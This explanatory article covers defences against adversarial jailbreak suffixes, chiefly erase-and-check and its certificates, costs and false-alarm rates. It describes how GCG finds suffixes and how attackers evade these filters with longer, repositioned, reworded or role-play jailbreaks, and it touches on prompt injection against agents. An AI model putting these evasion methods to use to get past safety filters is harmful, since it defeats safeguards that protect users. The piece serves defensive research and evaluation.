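# How defences that detect jailbreak suffixes cope with long and natural-language prompts

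## What is an adversarial suffix, and how can testing a prompt expose it?

Companies that offer chatbots train the language models behind them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as role-plays or invented scenarios. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually gibberish, that an attacker adds after a harmful request to make the model comply, without changing the request itself.

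Some defences exploit how artificial adversarial suffixes are. They delete parts of a prompt, or change it at random, and check whether this reveals a harmful request. They do well on the case researchers designed them for, a short request followed by a short nonsense suffix, but many real prompts look nothing like that.

### The basic case

Language models read text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of one. Suppose a harmful request is 16 tokens long, written here as R1 to R16. Alone, it gets a refusal. An attacker appends 20 tokens of nonsense, S1 to S20, and the resulting prompt of 36 tokens gets an answer:

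R1 R2 … R16 S1 S2 … S20

The lengths in the example prompt are realistic. Forbidden questions with no jailbreak text added averaged about 15 tokens in *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreak methods. The direct requests in HarmBench, a common test collection, average about 18 tokens according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). The best-known attack uses a 20-token suffix. In the example, the suffix makes up 56% of the prompt.

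A suffix of 20 meaningless tokens can change a model's reply because the model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If the reply opens with agreement instead of an apology, the model tends to continue that way, so a suffix can succeed largely by changing the first few words. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced this inside several small open models. Chat software inserts a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply. At those tokens, the suffix dominated the model's computation, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the formatting tokens, the models consistently refused requests that had previously succeeded. This suggests that a model can still refuse the request if a defence removes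 the suffix's influence.

### GCG and AdvBench

Suffixes became a research field in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a computer can find them automatically. Its search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that make an agreeing reply more probable. GCG needs access to a model's internal workings, so it runs on open models. It found a working suffix for 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and for 56 of 100 on Meta's Llama 2. A single suffix tuned on 25 requests together worked on 84 of 100 new requests to Llama 2.

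The suffixes also worked on closed models they had not been tuned on. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. This generous measure gave success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Without a suffix, the rates were 1.8%, 8.0% and zero. They told the companies before publishing, and warned that the supply of such strings was virtually unlimited. A list of known bad strings therefore offers little protection.

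The threat has since changed, though GCG still works on some newer open models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successes against gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested GCG on a related problem, prompt injection, where the hostile text sits in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts against the small open model Qwen3-4B. A rival method, which has a language model write and revise the attack in ordinary prose, succeeded in 45.2%, so fluent text is the bigger worry, at least in that setting. Transfer to closed models looks much weaker, as attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

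The 2023 work also introduced AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that became the usual test for suffix attacks and for defences against them. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) records that it began with 500 requests and later grew to 520, so both figures appear in the literature. The requests are short, and *Behind the Mask* (2025) points out that they tend to be direct about their harmful intent. They are also repetitive. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) complain in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of attacks and defences, that many merely rephrase a question about making a bomb. Recognising every request in AdvBench is therefore a fairly easy test for a filter.

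### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer, but it can be hard to decide which answers are harmful. The early method counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as a success, but such a reply can still be useless to the attacker.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much an attack's success rate depends on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three open models, using 50 AdvBench requests with near-duplicates removed. GCG's success rate against Llama 2 was 34% by keyword matching, 18% when a language model graded the replies against detailed instructions, and 4% with a trained classifier, a difference as large as a good defence might make.

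The number of tries matters too. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, that chance rises to about 60% after 90 tries, even though the attack has not improved. Success rates before and after a defence are therefore comparable only if the judge and the number of tries stayed the same. Comparing figures across papers is even riskier.

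### Two ways to expose a suffix

The obvious defence is a safety filter, a model that labels text harmful or safe. It can check the prompt before the chatbot receives it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. Filters work better than their reputation suggests. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten jailbreak methods against a range of filters and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every method. The drawback is false alarms, where a filter labels a harmless prompt harmful. For example, it might flag a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill".

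A filter on its own is vulnerable, though, because an attacker can tune a suffix against it just as well as against the chatbot. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, tuned suffixes against their own filter, which had recognised all 120 AdvBench requests in its test set when they had no suffix. Adding twelve tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

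Kumar and colleagues proposed a procedure called erase-and-check, which removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs the filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. Removing 20 tokens from the 36-token prompt leaves R1 to R16, the bare request, which the filter recognises. The defender does not need to know how long the suffix is, or whether there is one, because it is enough that one of the versions is the original request.

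Randomly altering the prompt exploits a different weakness. A GCG suffix comes from a long search for particular characters, and close variants tend not to work. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, altered 10% of the characters in such suffixes, and the attack success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of alteration. An ordinary request holds up better, since a sentence with a few typos is usually still readable. Their defence, SmoothLLM, runs the chatbot on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the outcomes. It doesn't have to locate the suffix, as long as the alterations disable the suffix and leave the request understandable.

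The test prompts were close to the basic case. In the Vicuna experiments, the suffix made up about 106 of a prompt's 179 characters on average, according to Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

Both ideas can come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that a defence holds against every attack within a stated limit. For deletion, if the filter flags the bare request and the defender tries every deletion of up to 20 tokens from the end, no suffix of 20 tokens or fewer can get the request through, because one of the deletions leaves the bare request. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 suffixes of length 20, and the guarantee covers all of them.

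The guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy and covers only suffixes up to the stated length. One version of the filter that Kumar and colleagues built recognised 92% of AdvBench's requests without a suffix, so they could certify only 92%. A certificate for defences that randomly change the prompt needs a further assumption about how easily suffixes break. The original certificate for SmoothLLM relied on the assumption that a suffix always fails once enough of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this certainty with a probability, since a few altered suffixes may still work.

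### Three meanings of "does not scale"

People who say that one of these defences does not scale may mean any of three problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The most familiar objection is the amount of computation required. In the basic example, deletion takes 21 runs of the filter, one on the whole prompt and 20 on shortened versions. Allowing for a longer suffix takes more runs, and if the added text might not be at the end, the number of deletions to try multiplies. Robey and colleagues argued early on that the computation needed to filter pieces of a prompt grows with the prompt's length and becomes intractable for most jailbreaks.

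Checking more versions of a prompt can also increase errors, which faster hardware does not prevent. The filter may wrongly flag any version of a harmless prompt, and a single mistake blocks the prompt. Kumar and colleagues found that the accuracy of a filter built on Llama 2 fell faster on safe prompts when they deleted blocks from anywhere in the prompt than when they deleted only from the end. They attributed this to the larger number of checks. A defence that is fast and needs little compute could still be unusable because it blocks too many ordinary questions.

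A certificate covers suffixes only up to a fixed length, while the number of possible attacks grows with every token the attacker may add. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, there are 32,000 times as many suffixes of 21 tokens as of 20, so if the attacker can use one extra token, a 20-token certificate covers about one in 32,000 of the possible strings. This count overstates the practical loss because nearly all of those strings would fail to jailbreak the model, but the attacker chooses which string to use and needs only one that works.

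Checking only a random sample of the deletions saves computation and gives the filter fewer chances to make a mistake, but the certificate no longer holds, because the sample may not include the deletion that removes the adversarial suffix.

### Length and variety

Prompts in actual use are long. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that the average request had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 by late 2025, and that programming requests routinely exceed 20,000. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports inputs from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens. Long prompts weaken the signal that a defence must detect, an effect called dilution. At the end of a 6,000-token prompt, the 20-token suffix makes up 0.3% of the text, down from 56%. The harmful request's share shrinks too, so even after the suffix and nothing else is deleted, the filter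 has to pick out 16 harmful tokens among 5,980.

A separate difficulty is that the added text can vary in position and fluency. An attacker can put it in the middle of a prompt or scatter it token by token, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that GCG text sometimes worked better at the front than at the end. A defender can spot nonsense by its high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it a very low probability, but added text that reads like normal English does not stand out in this way.

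The hardest attacks for these defences have no separable added part. In a natural-language attack, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, the harmful request may be part of the story, leaving no clear place to cut the prompt. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), jailbreak prompts shared online averaged 555 tokens, and most were close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts. Lin and colleagues judge that defences built for suffixes are less effective once attacks become more diverse.

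Length and variety do not always occur together. A 6,000-token document with 20 nonsense tokens at the end is long but simple, and one of the same 21 runs of the filter will check it without the suffix. Requests disguised in prose can be short. Those that *Test-Time Safety Alignment* draws from the WildJailbreak collection average about 142 tokens, which is tiny compared with current traffic, yet there may be no deletion that turns such a prompt back into a plain request.

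## What does erase-and-check guarantee?

Deleting exactly the text that someone added to a request restores the original request. Erase-and-check's whole guarantee and its limits both follow from this.

### The procedure

Kumar and colleagues' suffix version of erase-and-check first runs the filter on the whole prompt. It then deletes tokens from the end one at a time and runs the filter again after each deletion. The defender sets the maximum number of tokens to delete, called the maximum erase length, d. The procedure stops and blocks the prompt as soon as the filter flags any version. If nothing is flagged after d deletions, it passes the original prompt to the chatbot.

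With d set to 20, the filter first runs on all 36 tokens of the prompt from the basic case. If the suffix causes it to miss the harmful request, it runs on R1 to R16 followed by S1 to S19, then on R1 to R16 followed by S1 to S18, and so on. The filter may flag any of these versions, since each contains less of the suffix. If it flags none of them, the twentieth deletion leaves only R1 to R16, and the filter checks the request without the suffix.

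Since the defender doesn't know how long the suffix is, the maximum erase length d will often be larger than necessary. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a six-word suffix and a d of ten. The sixth deletion restores the request, and the next four would cut off its last words. This hardly matters for a harmful prompt, because the procedure stops at the first flag. But with a harmless prompt, every deletion removes text the user meant to write, and the prompt is accepted only if the filter passes every version.

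### The proof

The full prompt, P + S, is a request P followed by a suffix S of l tokens. It has |P| + l tokens, where |P| is the number of tokens in P. Deleting i tokens from the end leaves the first |P| + l − i tokens, so when i equals l, the remaining tokens are exactly P.

If the filter flags P, erase-and-check blocks P + S for every suffix S of at most d tokens. The procedure tries every i from 0 to d unless it blocks the prompt sooner. When i equals the length of S, it runs the filter on P itself. One flag is enough to block the prompt, even if the filter doesn't flag the other versions.

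Some filters don't always give the same answer to the same text, particularly when the filter is itself a language model. The argument then works with probabilities:

Pr[erase-and-check blocks P + S] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P], whenever l ≤ d

Averaging both sides over a collection of harmful requests gives the paper's theorem that erase-and-check detects at least as large a share of the attacked requests as the filter detects of the same requests without the attack.

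The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker found the suffix. The attacker may know d, have full access to the filter and choose a different suffix for every request, because the inequality holds for each request separately. The defender can work out the certified detection rate without any examples of attacks, by running the filter on requests without suffixes.

The certified rate doesn't depend on d. A filter that recognises 92% of bare requests gives a certified rate of 92% whether d is 20 or 200. Kumar and colleagues left out a chart of this rate because all the bars would have been the same height. However, a larger d requires more computation and leads to more mistakes on harmless prompts.

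The theorem does not quite cover a working system, because the proof treats a prompt as a sequence of tokens, while users send text that software then splits into tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, note that even an extra space between a request and a suffix can change the tokens considerably. If the last letters of the request and the first letters of the suffix end up in one token, no deletion leaves exactly the original request. The nearest version has a few letters too many or too few. A decent filter would probably still recognise it, but strictly speaking the theorem no longer applies. Kumar and colleagues deal with a related case, where the added text splits one of the request's own tokens. They turn the remaining tokens back into text before running the filter, which rejoins the two halves.

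### Suffix, insertion and infusion

So far the added text has been at the end. If the attacker puts the same 20 tokens at the front, deleting tokens from the end removes the request first, and after 16 deletions only the nonsense is left. Kumar and colleagues therefore define three modes, which differ in where the attacker may add text and what the defender deletes.

| Mode | What the attacker may add | What the defender deletes | Largest d in the Llama 2 tests |
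|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | One block at the end | Up to d tokens from the end | 30 |
| Insertion | One block anywhere | Every possible block of up to d tokens | 12 |
| Infusion | Separate tokens anywhere | Every possible set of up to d tokens | 3 |

In insertion mode, the prompt might be R1 to R8, then S1 to S20, then R9 to R16. Insertion mode tries deleting the 20 tokens from position 9 to position 28, which leaves the whole request, R1 to R16. Deleting 20 tokens from the end would leave R1 to R8 and S1 to S8, which contains only half the request. Insertion mode also covers a block at the start or end of the prompt, since it tries every position.

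Insertion mode extends to several blocks. The defender must choose the maximum number of blocks, k, in advance, and then tries every way of deleting k blocks of up to d tokens each. With k = 2 and d = 6, this can remove up to 12 tokens, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses three blocks.

Infusion is the most general mode, because the attacker can scatter individual tokens throughout the request. The defender tries erasing every set of up to d tokens, adjacent or not, and one of those sets consists of exactly the added tokens. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that worked this way when they wrote the paper, but they included the mode to prepare for future ones.

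The proof and the certified detection rate are the same in all three modes, because one of the versions must be P. But infusion mode produces so many more versions than suffix mode that the Llama 2 tests of infusion, on a sample of 30 harmless prompts, stopped at three tokens. A guarantee against three scattered tokens doesn't cover an ordinary 20-token GCG suffix, so in practice infusion can protect against less than suffix mode, although it is more general.

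### How accurate the filters are

Kumar and colleagues built two filters to use inside the procedure.

For the first, they instructed Llama 2 to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and to choose "not harmful" if the request was unclear, or too short and incomplete. The second instruction is sensible because the defence produces many half-sentences, but it could also make the filter more lenient towards vague harmful requests. The software treated any reply without the words "not harmful" as a flag.

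The 92% detection rate is for this filter. Kumar and colleagues drew 60,000 samples from AdvBench's 520 requests to average out the randomness in Llama 2's answers, so the figure is precise to within a percentage point for AdvBench. It doesn't measure how well the filter would do on requests with other wording or on other subjects.

The second filter was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, which they trained to classify text as harmful or safe. The training data had 400 AdvBench requests and 400 harmless prompts, and they kept another 120 of each for testing. They also trained it on harmless prompts with parts deleted, so that it would learn to accept fragments. They left the harmful requests whole, because part of a harmful request may be harmless. They deleted parts of the prompts in the same way as the erase-and-check mode in use, so a defender has to choose a mode before training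 the filter.

DistilBERT flagged all 120 harmful test requests, which makes the certified rate 100%. When the same filter was used alone, twelve well-chosen tokens reduced its detection rate to zero, so the erase-and-check procedure makes a large difference. The 100% still calls for some caution. With no misses in 120 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5% at 95% confidence, even for requests drawn from the same source. AdvBench is also so repetitive that many of the test requests probably closely resembled requests in the training data.

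A defence could also reach 100% by blocking everything, so the results on harmless prompts matter as much. In suffix mode, erase-and-check passed more than 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. The Llama 2 figure was 94% in an earlier version of the paper. These rates are measurements and are not guaranteed.

The harmless prompts were also easy for a filter to recognise as safe. Kumar and colleagues got them by asking ChatGPT for lists of safe and useful prompts, which included questions about Marie Curie, solar energy and Halloween traditions. Questions about medicines, historical weapons or computer security would be a harder test, and they are common in real use.

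Kumar and colleagues chose not to certify harmless prompts against attack because, they argued, nobody wants their own safe prompt rejected. That is reasonable for a person typing into a chatbot, but less convincing for an AI agent that reads emails and web pages, since a third party could plant a harmful-looking sentence in them to get the whole task blocked.

### Why one flag works better than a vote

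Erase-and-check blocks a prompt if the filter flags even one version of it. Randomised smoothing, the more established approach, comes from image classification and takes a majority vote over many altered copies. To compare the two, Kumar and colleagues kept erase-and-check's deletions but blocked a prompt only if the filter flagged most of its versions.

With d set to 20, there are 21 versions, so a majority is 11. If the suffix has l tokens, the l versions with fewer than l tokens deleted still contain some of it, and in the worst case the filter passes them all. The other 21 − l versions contain only the request or its opening words, and the filter must flag at least 11 of them to reach a majority. So l can be at most 10, which is half of d.

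The vote has a second weakness. Most of the versions without any suffix are requests with their endings cut off, and the filter may not find those harmful. Let s be the number of versions that the filter flags when the request has no suffix. Kumar and colleagues prove that the longest suffix a majority vote could possibly certify is

min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋)

where ⌊d/2⌋ means d/2 rounded down.

Suppose the filter recognises a 16-token request with up to four tokens missing. It flags the whole request and four shortened versions, so s is 5 and the limit for voting is 4 tokens. Even that limit is too high, because five flags out of 21 are not a majority and the vote would let the request through with no suffix. Erase-and-check certifies the same request against suffixes of up to 20 tokens. When Kumar and colleagues calculated the limit for 50 AdvBench requests, voting did far worse than erase-and-check.

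The single-flag rule works because deleting words affects harmful and harmless prompts differently. A question about Marie Curie nearly always stays harmless when words are cut, but a request for bomb-making instructions may or may not stay harmful. A flag on one version is therefore much stronger evidence that the original prompt is harmful than a pass is that it's harmless, yet a vote counts the two equally.

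The drawback is that one mistake on any version blocks a harmless prompt, whereas a majority vote over 21 versions would need 11 mistakes. But erase-and-check can certify much more. For defences that replace tokens at random, Chen and colleagues certified an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt with one filter, and 6.41 in a suffix setting with another. Those certificates cover replaced tokens, not added ones, so the comparison with erase-and-check's 20 is rough.

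### Fluent suffixes

The proof depends on the suffix's length, not on whether it is readable, so it applies equally to 20 tokens of perfect English and 20 tokens of gibberish. This is an advantage over perplexity filters. By 2023 there were already automatic attacks, including two separate ones named AutoDAN, that wrote readable text to get past such filters. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee covers the output of either AutoDAN if it fits within d tokens and the chosen mode.

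Erase-and-check can handle a harmful request followed by a short, persuasive sentence, so natural language alone does not defeat it. But the persuasive text in jailbreaks is usually longer than 20 tokens.

Because erase-and-check covers every possible suffix, it also blocks some harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that adding 20 tokens can be enough to make a harmful request safe, for example by telling the model to refuse and explain the danger. A filter could correctly pass the combined text, but erase-and-check must block it, because one of the deletions removes the added tokens and leaves the harmful request on its own. The same thing happens when a teacher or content moderator quotes a harmful request and then asks a short question about it. A better filter won't solve this, because the guarantee requires blocking the prompt whenever the filter flags the quoted request. A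 larger d makes the problem worse, because erase-and-check can then delete longer questions.

### What gets past the guarantee

The simplest way for an attacker to get around the guarantee is to add more text. With a 21-token suffix and d set to 20, the shortest version the filter checks is R1 to R16 followed by S1. The guarantee no longer applies, but the filter may well flag that version anyway. To succeed, the attacker needs a suffix that fools the filter at every length from 21 tokens down to one. If the added text runs to hundreds of tokens, though, as it does in many of the jailbreaks that people share online, deleting 20 barely changes the prompt.

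The guarantee also doesn't apply when the adversarial text is somewhere the chosen mode doesn't cover, such as a prefix in suffix mode. The defender can switch to a more general mode, but it requires checking many more versions of the prompt.

All three modes assume that the attacker leaves the request's own tokens intact and in order. If the attacker replaces a word, erasing tokens can't restore the original. The theorem still holds, but P is now the reworded request, so the guarantee is only as strong as the filter's accuracy on that wording. The 92% and 100% figures come from AdvBench's bluntly phrased requests, so they don't carry over. Kumar and colleagues left attacks that change the request to future work.

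A filter's accuracy can vary a lot when the wording of a request changes. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses formal verification, a mathematical check that covers whole regions of harmful meaning rather than a list of test prompts. At the threshold the paper treats as optimal for each classifier, certified coverage was 90% for one based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama 3.1 and 55% for one based on BERT, a relative of DistilBERT. Erase-and-check guarantees that the filter checks the harmful request. A method of this kind might one day add a guarantee that the filter detects the request in different words.

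If the filter misses a harmful request on its own, erase-and-check can't guarantee catching that request with a suffix added. Kumar and colleagues describe their method as ineffective for the 8% of requests that Llama 2 misses when used as the filter. This slightly overstates the problem, because the filter might still flag another version of the prompt, but a defender can't rely on that.

A prompt that is entirely a role-play or an invented scenario may contain no bare request to recover. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested such jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions* and found that deleting up to half of the prompt did not change the attack success rate.

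### The test prompts were very short

The harmful requests in Kumar and colleagues' experiments were 8 to 33 tokens long with Llama's tokenizer, and averaged 16. The harmless prompts had the same range and averaged just under 15. DistilBERT's tokenizer gave slightly lower averages. Every prompt was at most a short sentence or two, so the experiments don't show how well erase-and-check handles long prompts.

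The good results on harmless prompts at large values of d come partly from prompts that were too short to use the full range of deletions. A 15-token prompt has only 14 shortened versions with any text left in them, so raising d from 15 to 30 adds no checks. Kumar and colleagues note that the number of versions grew slowly at larger erase lengths for this reason. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens would go through all 31 checks when d is 30, with more chances for a mistake.

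For harmful prompts, the theorem holds at any length, but it becomes less useful as prompts get longer. Suppose the 6,000-token prompt described earlier consists of a harmless report, then the request, then the suffix. If we treat the report and the request together as P, the guarantee equals the filter's accuracy on that long, almost entirely harmless text, which nobody measured in these experiments. If we treat only the 16-token request as P, the filter's accuracy on P is known, but the report and the suffix both count as added text, which comes in two blocks and is far longer than any d in the tests.

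## How do cost and false alarms grow with length, and do shortcuts help?

Erase-and-check runs its filter again for every deletion it tries. Each run takes time and adds to the risk of a false alarm.

### Counting the calls

Suffix mode takes d + 1 calls, one for the whole prompt and one for each deletion. The prompt's length in tokens, n, doesn't affect this number as long as n is greater than d. With d set to 20, a 36-token prompt and a 1,000-token prompt both take 21 calls.

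In insertion mode, the defender tries every block of up to d neighbouring tokens. A block of one token can start at n positions, a block of two at n − 1 positions, and a block of d tokens at n − d + 1. Adding these up, with one more call for the whole prompt, gives

nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1

When d is much smaller than n, this is about nd, so doubling the length of the prompt roughly doubles the number of calls.

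To cover k separate blocks, the defender must check every combination of choices for each block, so the number of versions grows as (nd)^k, where n is the prompt length and d is the maximum block length in tokens. For two blocks of up to 20 tokens each in a 1,000-token prompt, the defender must check nearly 200 million versions, even when counting each pair only once.

In infusion mode, which covers scattered tokens, the number of versions grows roughly as n^d, so each extra token the defender wants to cover multiplies it. The 36-token prompt has 7,807 versions when d is 3, about 2.4 million when d is 6, and about 55 billion when d is 20.

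| Where the added text may be | 36 tokens, d = 20 | 1,000 tokens, d = 20 | 320 tokens, d = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | 21 | 21 | 301 |
| One block anywhere | 531 | 19,811 | 51,151 |
| Scattered tokens | 55 billion | about 3 × 10^41 | about 2 × 10^96 |

Counting calls underestimates the computation that long prompts require, because each call also has more text to process. In suffix mode with d at 20, the 21 versions of a 36-token prompt contain 546 tokens, while those of a 6,000-token prompt contain 125,790, about 230 times as many. In insertion mode, the filter has to process nearly 20 million tokens for a 1,000-token prompt.

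Computing time grows even faster for very long texts. Language models use self-attention to work out how the tokens in a text relate to one another, and *QuadSentinel* (2025), which describes a safety system for groups of AI agents, puts the time for this step in proportion to n². In insertion mode the number of calls also grows with n, so the total self-attention work grows with n³, and a prompt ten times as long needs a thousand times as much. This matters less for short prompts, because most of the time in each call goes to other parts of the computation, which grow only in proportion to n.

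### Is the method intractable?

In suffix mode with a fixed d, the number of filter calls does not grow with the length of the prompt, so Robey and colleagues' objection that the computation does grow is wrong about the number of calls. Their defence, SmoothLLM, typically uses up to 20 runs of the chatbot, about as many as the 21 filter calls here, and each run has to write a reply, while a filter call only has to produce a label.

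*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, makes the same criticism more strongly, calling erase-and-check "exponentially computationally intensive". This is true only of infusion mode. The paper also attributes the computation to repeated runs of the protected chatbot, but Kumar and colleagues ran a separate filter, which was very small in the DistilBERT version.

The objection is stronger for longer attacks. To cover 300 added tokens, the defender needs a d of 300. If those tokens follow a 20-token request, suffix mode takes 301 calls and insertion mode takes 51,151. Jailbreaks that people share online average more than 300 tokens. Because the defender has to choose d in advance, the number of calls depends on the longest attack the defender wants to cover. If an attack can fill most of the prompt, that is nearly the same as depending on the prompt's length.

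Harmless prompts account for most of this computation because they go through every call. In ordinary traffic, where most prompts are harmless, the average computation per prompt is close to the maximum.

Robey and colleagues count about 256,000 queries for GCG to find one suffix at its default settings, so even 19,811 filter calls would be fewer than the attack needs. But the attacker can reuse a suffix that works, while the defender has to repeat the filter calls for every prompt.

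### Measured times

Kumar and colleagues timed the procedure on harmless prompts using one Nvidia A100 GPU. With DistilBERT as the filter, insertion mode took 0.02 seconds per prompt with no deletions, 0.28 seconds with d at 10, and 0.30 seconds with d at 20 or 30.

The time levels off because, as in suffix mode, the prompts were too short for larger values of d to add checks. A typical 14-token prompt has only 105 blocks to delete, so the 0.30 seconds covers about 106 calls at roughly 3 milliseconds each. This timing doesn't show that insertion mode is fast for large values of d.

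The infusion times rose much faster, although the prompts were the same.

| Scattered tokens covered | Versions of a 14-token prompt | Measured time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106 | 0.32 seconds |
| 4 | 1,471 | 4.59 seconds |
| 6 | 6,476 | 28.11 seconds |

These times also work out to 3 or 4 milliseconds per call. At that rate, insertion mode with d at 20 would take about 1.6 seconds for the 36-token prompt and about a minute for a 1,000-token prompt. Covering six scattered tokens would take about two hours for the 36-token prompt. The estimates are too low for long prompts because each call is slower, and DistilBERT can't process more than 512 tokens at once. Newer chips would shorten all these times but wouldn't change how they grow.

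DistilBERT was up to 20 times faster than Llama 2 in suffix mode and up to 40 times faster in insertion mode, which implies that Llama 2 needed about ten seconds to check a prompt of one short sentence. Kumar and colleagues stopped at a d of 12 for Llama 2 in insertion mode because running time and accuracy both got significantly worse beyond that. A d of 12 doesn't cover an ordinary 20-token GCG suffix moved to the middle of a request.

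### How false alarms compound

Suppose the filter wrongly flags a harmless text with probability f, and its errors on different versions are independent. The chance that it wrongly flags at least one of m versions, and so blocks the prompt, is

1 − (1 − f)^m

A false-alarm rate f of 0.1% per call would be excellent for a filter that runs once per prompt. But the chance of blocking a harmless prompt rises to 2% over 21 calls, 26% over 301 and 41% over 531. With 19,811 calls, the defence would block practically every prompt.

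To keep the chance of any false alarm at 2% over 531 calls, the filter could wrongly flag harmless text only once in about 26,000 calls. Over 19,811 calls, it could do so only once in about a million. Confirming that a filter meets the second rate would take millions of harmless test texts.

Real errors are not independent, though, because two versions of a prompt that differ by one deleted token contain almost the same words, and a filter that passes one will usually pass the other. If the errors coincided perfectly, the false alarm rate would stay at 0.1% no matter how many versions the defender checked. The true rate should be between 0.1% and the formula's result.

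There is some direct evidence that a filter tends to give all the shortened versions of a prompt the same label. Pratap and colleagues ran a version of erase-and-check on jailbreak prompts averaging roughly 400 tokens and collected 1,800 records. In every record, the filter gave all the shortened versions the same label, which was safe in 84% of the records and unsafe in the other 16%. They didn't test ordinary harmless prompts, so the evidence for those is only indirect.

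Kumar and colleagues' results on harmless prompts are also far better than the formula suggests. Of 120 prompts, DistilBERT in insertion mode blocked none with no deletions and two at each of d = 10, 20 and 30. In infusion mode it blocked none with up to four tokens deleted and one with six. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the defence would have blocked nearly all 120 prompts, because it checks 6,476 versions of a typical prompt. Either DistilBERT's error rate per call was far below 0.1%, or its errors were concentrated in a few prompts. The published figures don't show which.

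DistilBERT probably did well partly because it was trained on fragments of harmless prompts. In infusion mode, those fragments were missing at most three tokens, but DistilBERT still did well when six were missing. Llama 2, whose accuracy fell faster, had no such training.

On 30 harmless prompts, with d set to 6 for each block, Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy fell and running time rose much faster when the defence covered two insertions instead of one. For a 14-token prompt, covering the second insertion raises the number of versions from 70 to about 1,400.

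The false-alarm rate on long prompts is hard to predict, because they have more versions to check but those versions are also more alike. Deleting 20 tokens from 6,000 removes only 0.3% of the text, so if the filter scores the full prompt as clearly safe, it will probably score the shortened versions the same way. The risk is greater for harmless prompts that already score as borderline, such as a long security report or a discussion of overdoses, because the filter flags the whole prompt if it flags even one of 100,000 versions. Average accuracy on questions about solar energy and Halloween is weak evidence of how often it would wrongly flag prompts like these.

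### Three shortcuts

Kumar and colleagues also proposed three faster methods for defenders who don't need the certificate. They tested all three with DistilBERT as the filter, on suffixes of up to 20 tokens that they had tuned with GCG to fool it.

RandEC, short for randomised erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt and on a random sample of the shortened versions. With d at 20 and a 30% sample, it checks six shortened versions, making seven calls in all. RandEC detected more than 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. It can't cause more false alarms than the full procedure.

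Checking 30% of the versions catches 90% of the attacks, so the filter must usually have recognised several versions of each attack, including some with a few suffix tokens left over or a few words of the request missing. If it flagged only the bare request, a sample of six of the 20 shortened versions would include that request just 30% of the time. If it flagged six of the 20, the sample would contain at least one of them 92% of the time.

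An attacker could exploit this by tuning the suffix so that every partly shortened version also passes the filter. Only the bare request would then be sure to raise a flag, and even with a perfect filter, RandEC would be guaranteed to catch the attack only 30% of the time. If the defender draws a new sample for each attempt, the attacker would have up to a 91% chance of getting through at least once in two attempts. The tests don't cover this case, because the suffixes were tuned against the filter alone.

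The number of calls RandEC needs also grows with prompt length in insertion mode. Checking 30% of the deletions for a 1,000-token prompt still takes more than 5,900 calls. A fixed budget of 100 calls would have only a 0.5% chance of including any particular deletion. The useful deletions are all near the added text, so a longer prompt mainly adds useless ones.

In each round, GreedyEC tries removing each remaining token, one at a time, and keeps the deletion that most increases the filter's harmfulness score. If the filter then rates the text as more likely harmful than safe, GreedyEC blocks the prompt. If not, it starts another round. With nine rounds, it detected over 94% of the attacks and took less than 0.06 seconds per prompt.

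Nine deletions can't remove a 20-token suffix, but they only have to damage it enough for the filter to detect the harmful request again. GreedyEC also makes no assumption about where the added text is, so the defender doesn't have to choose a mode.

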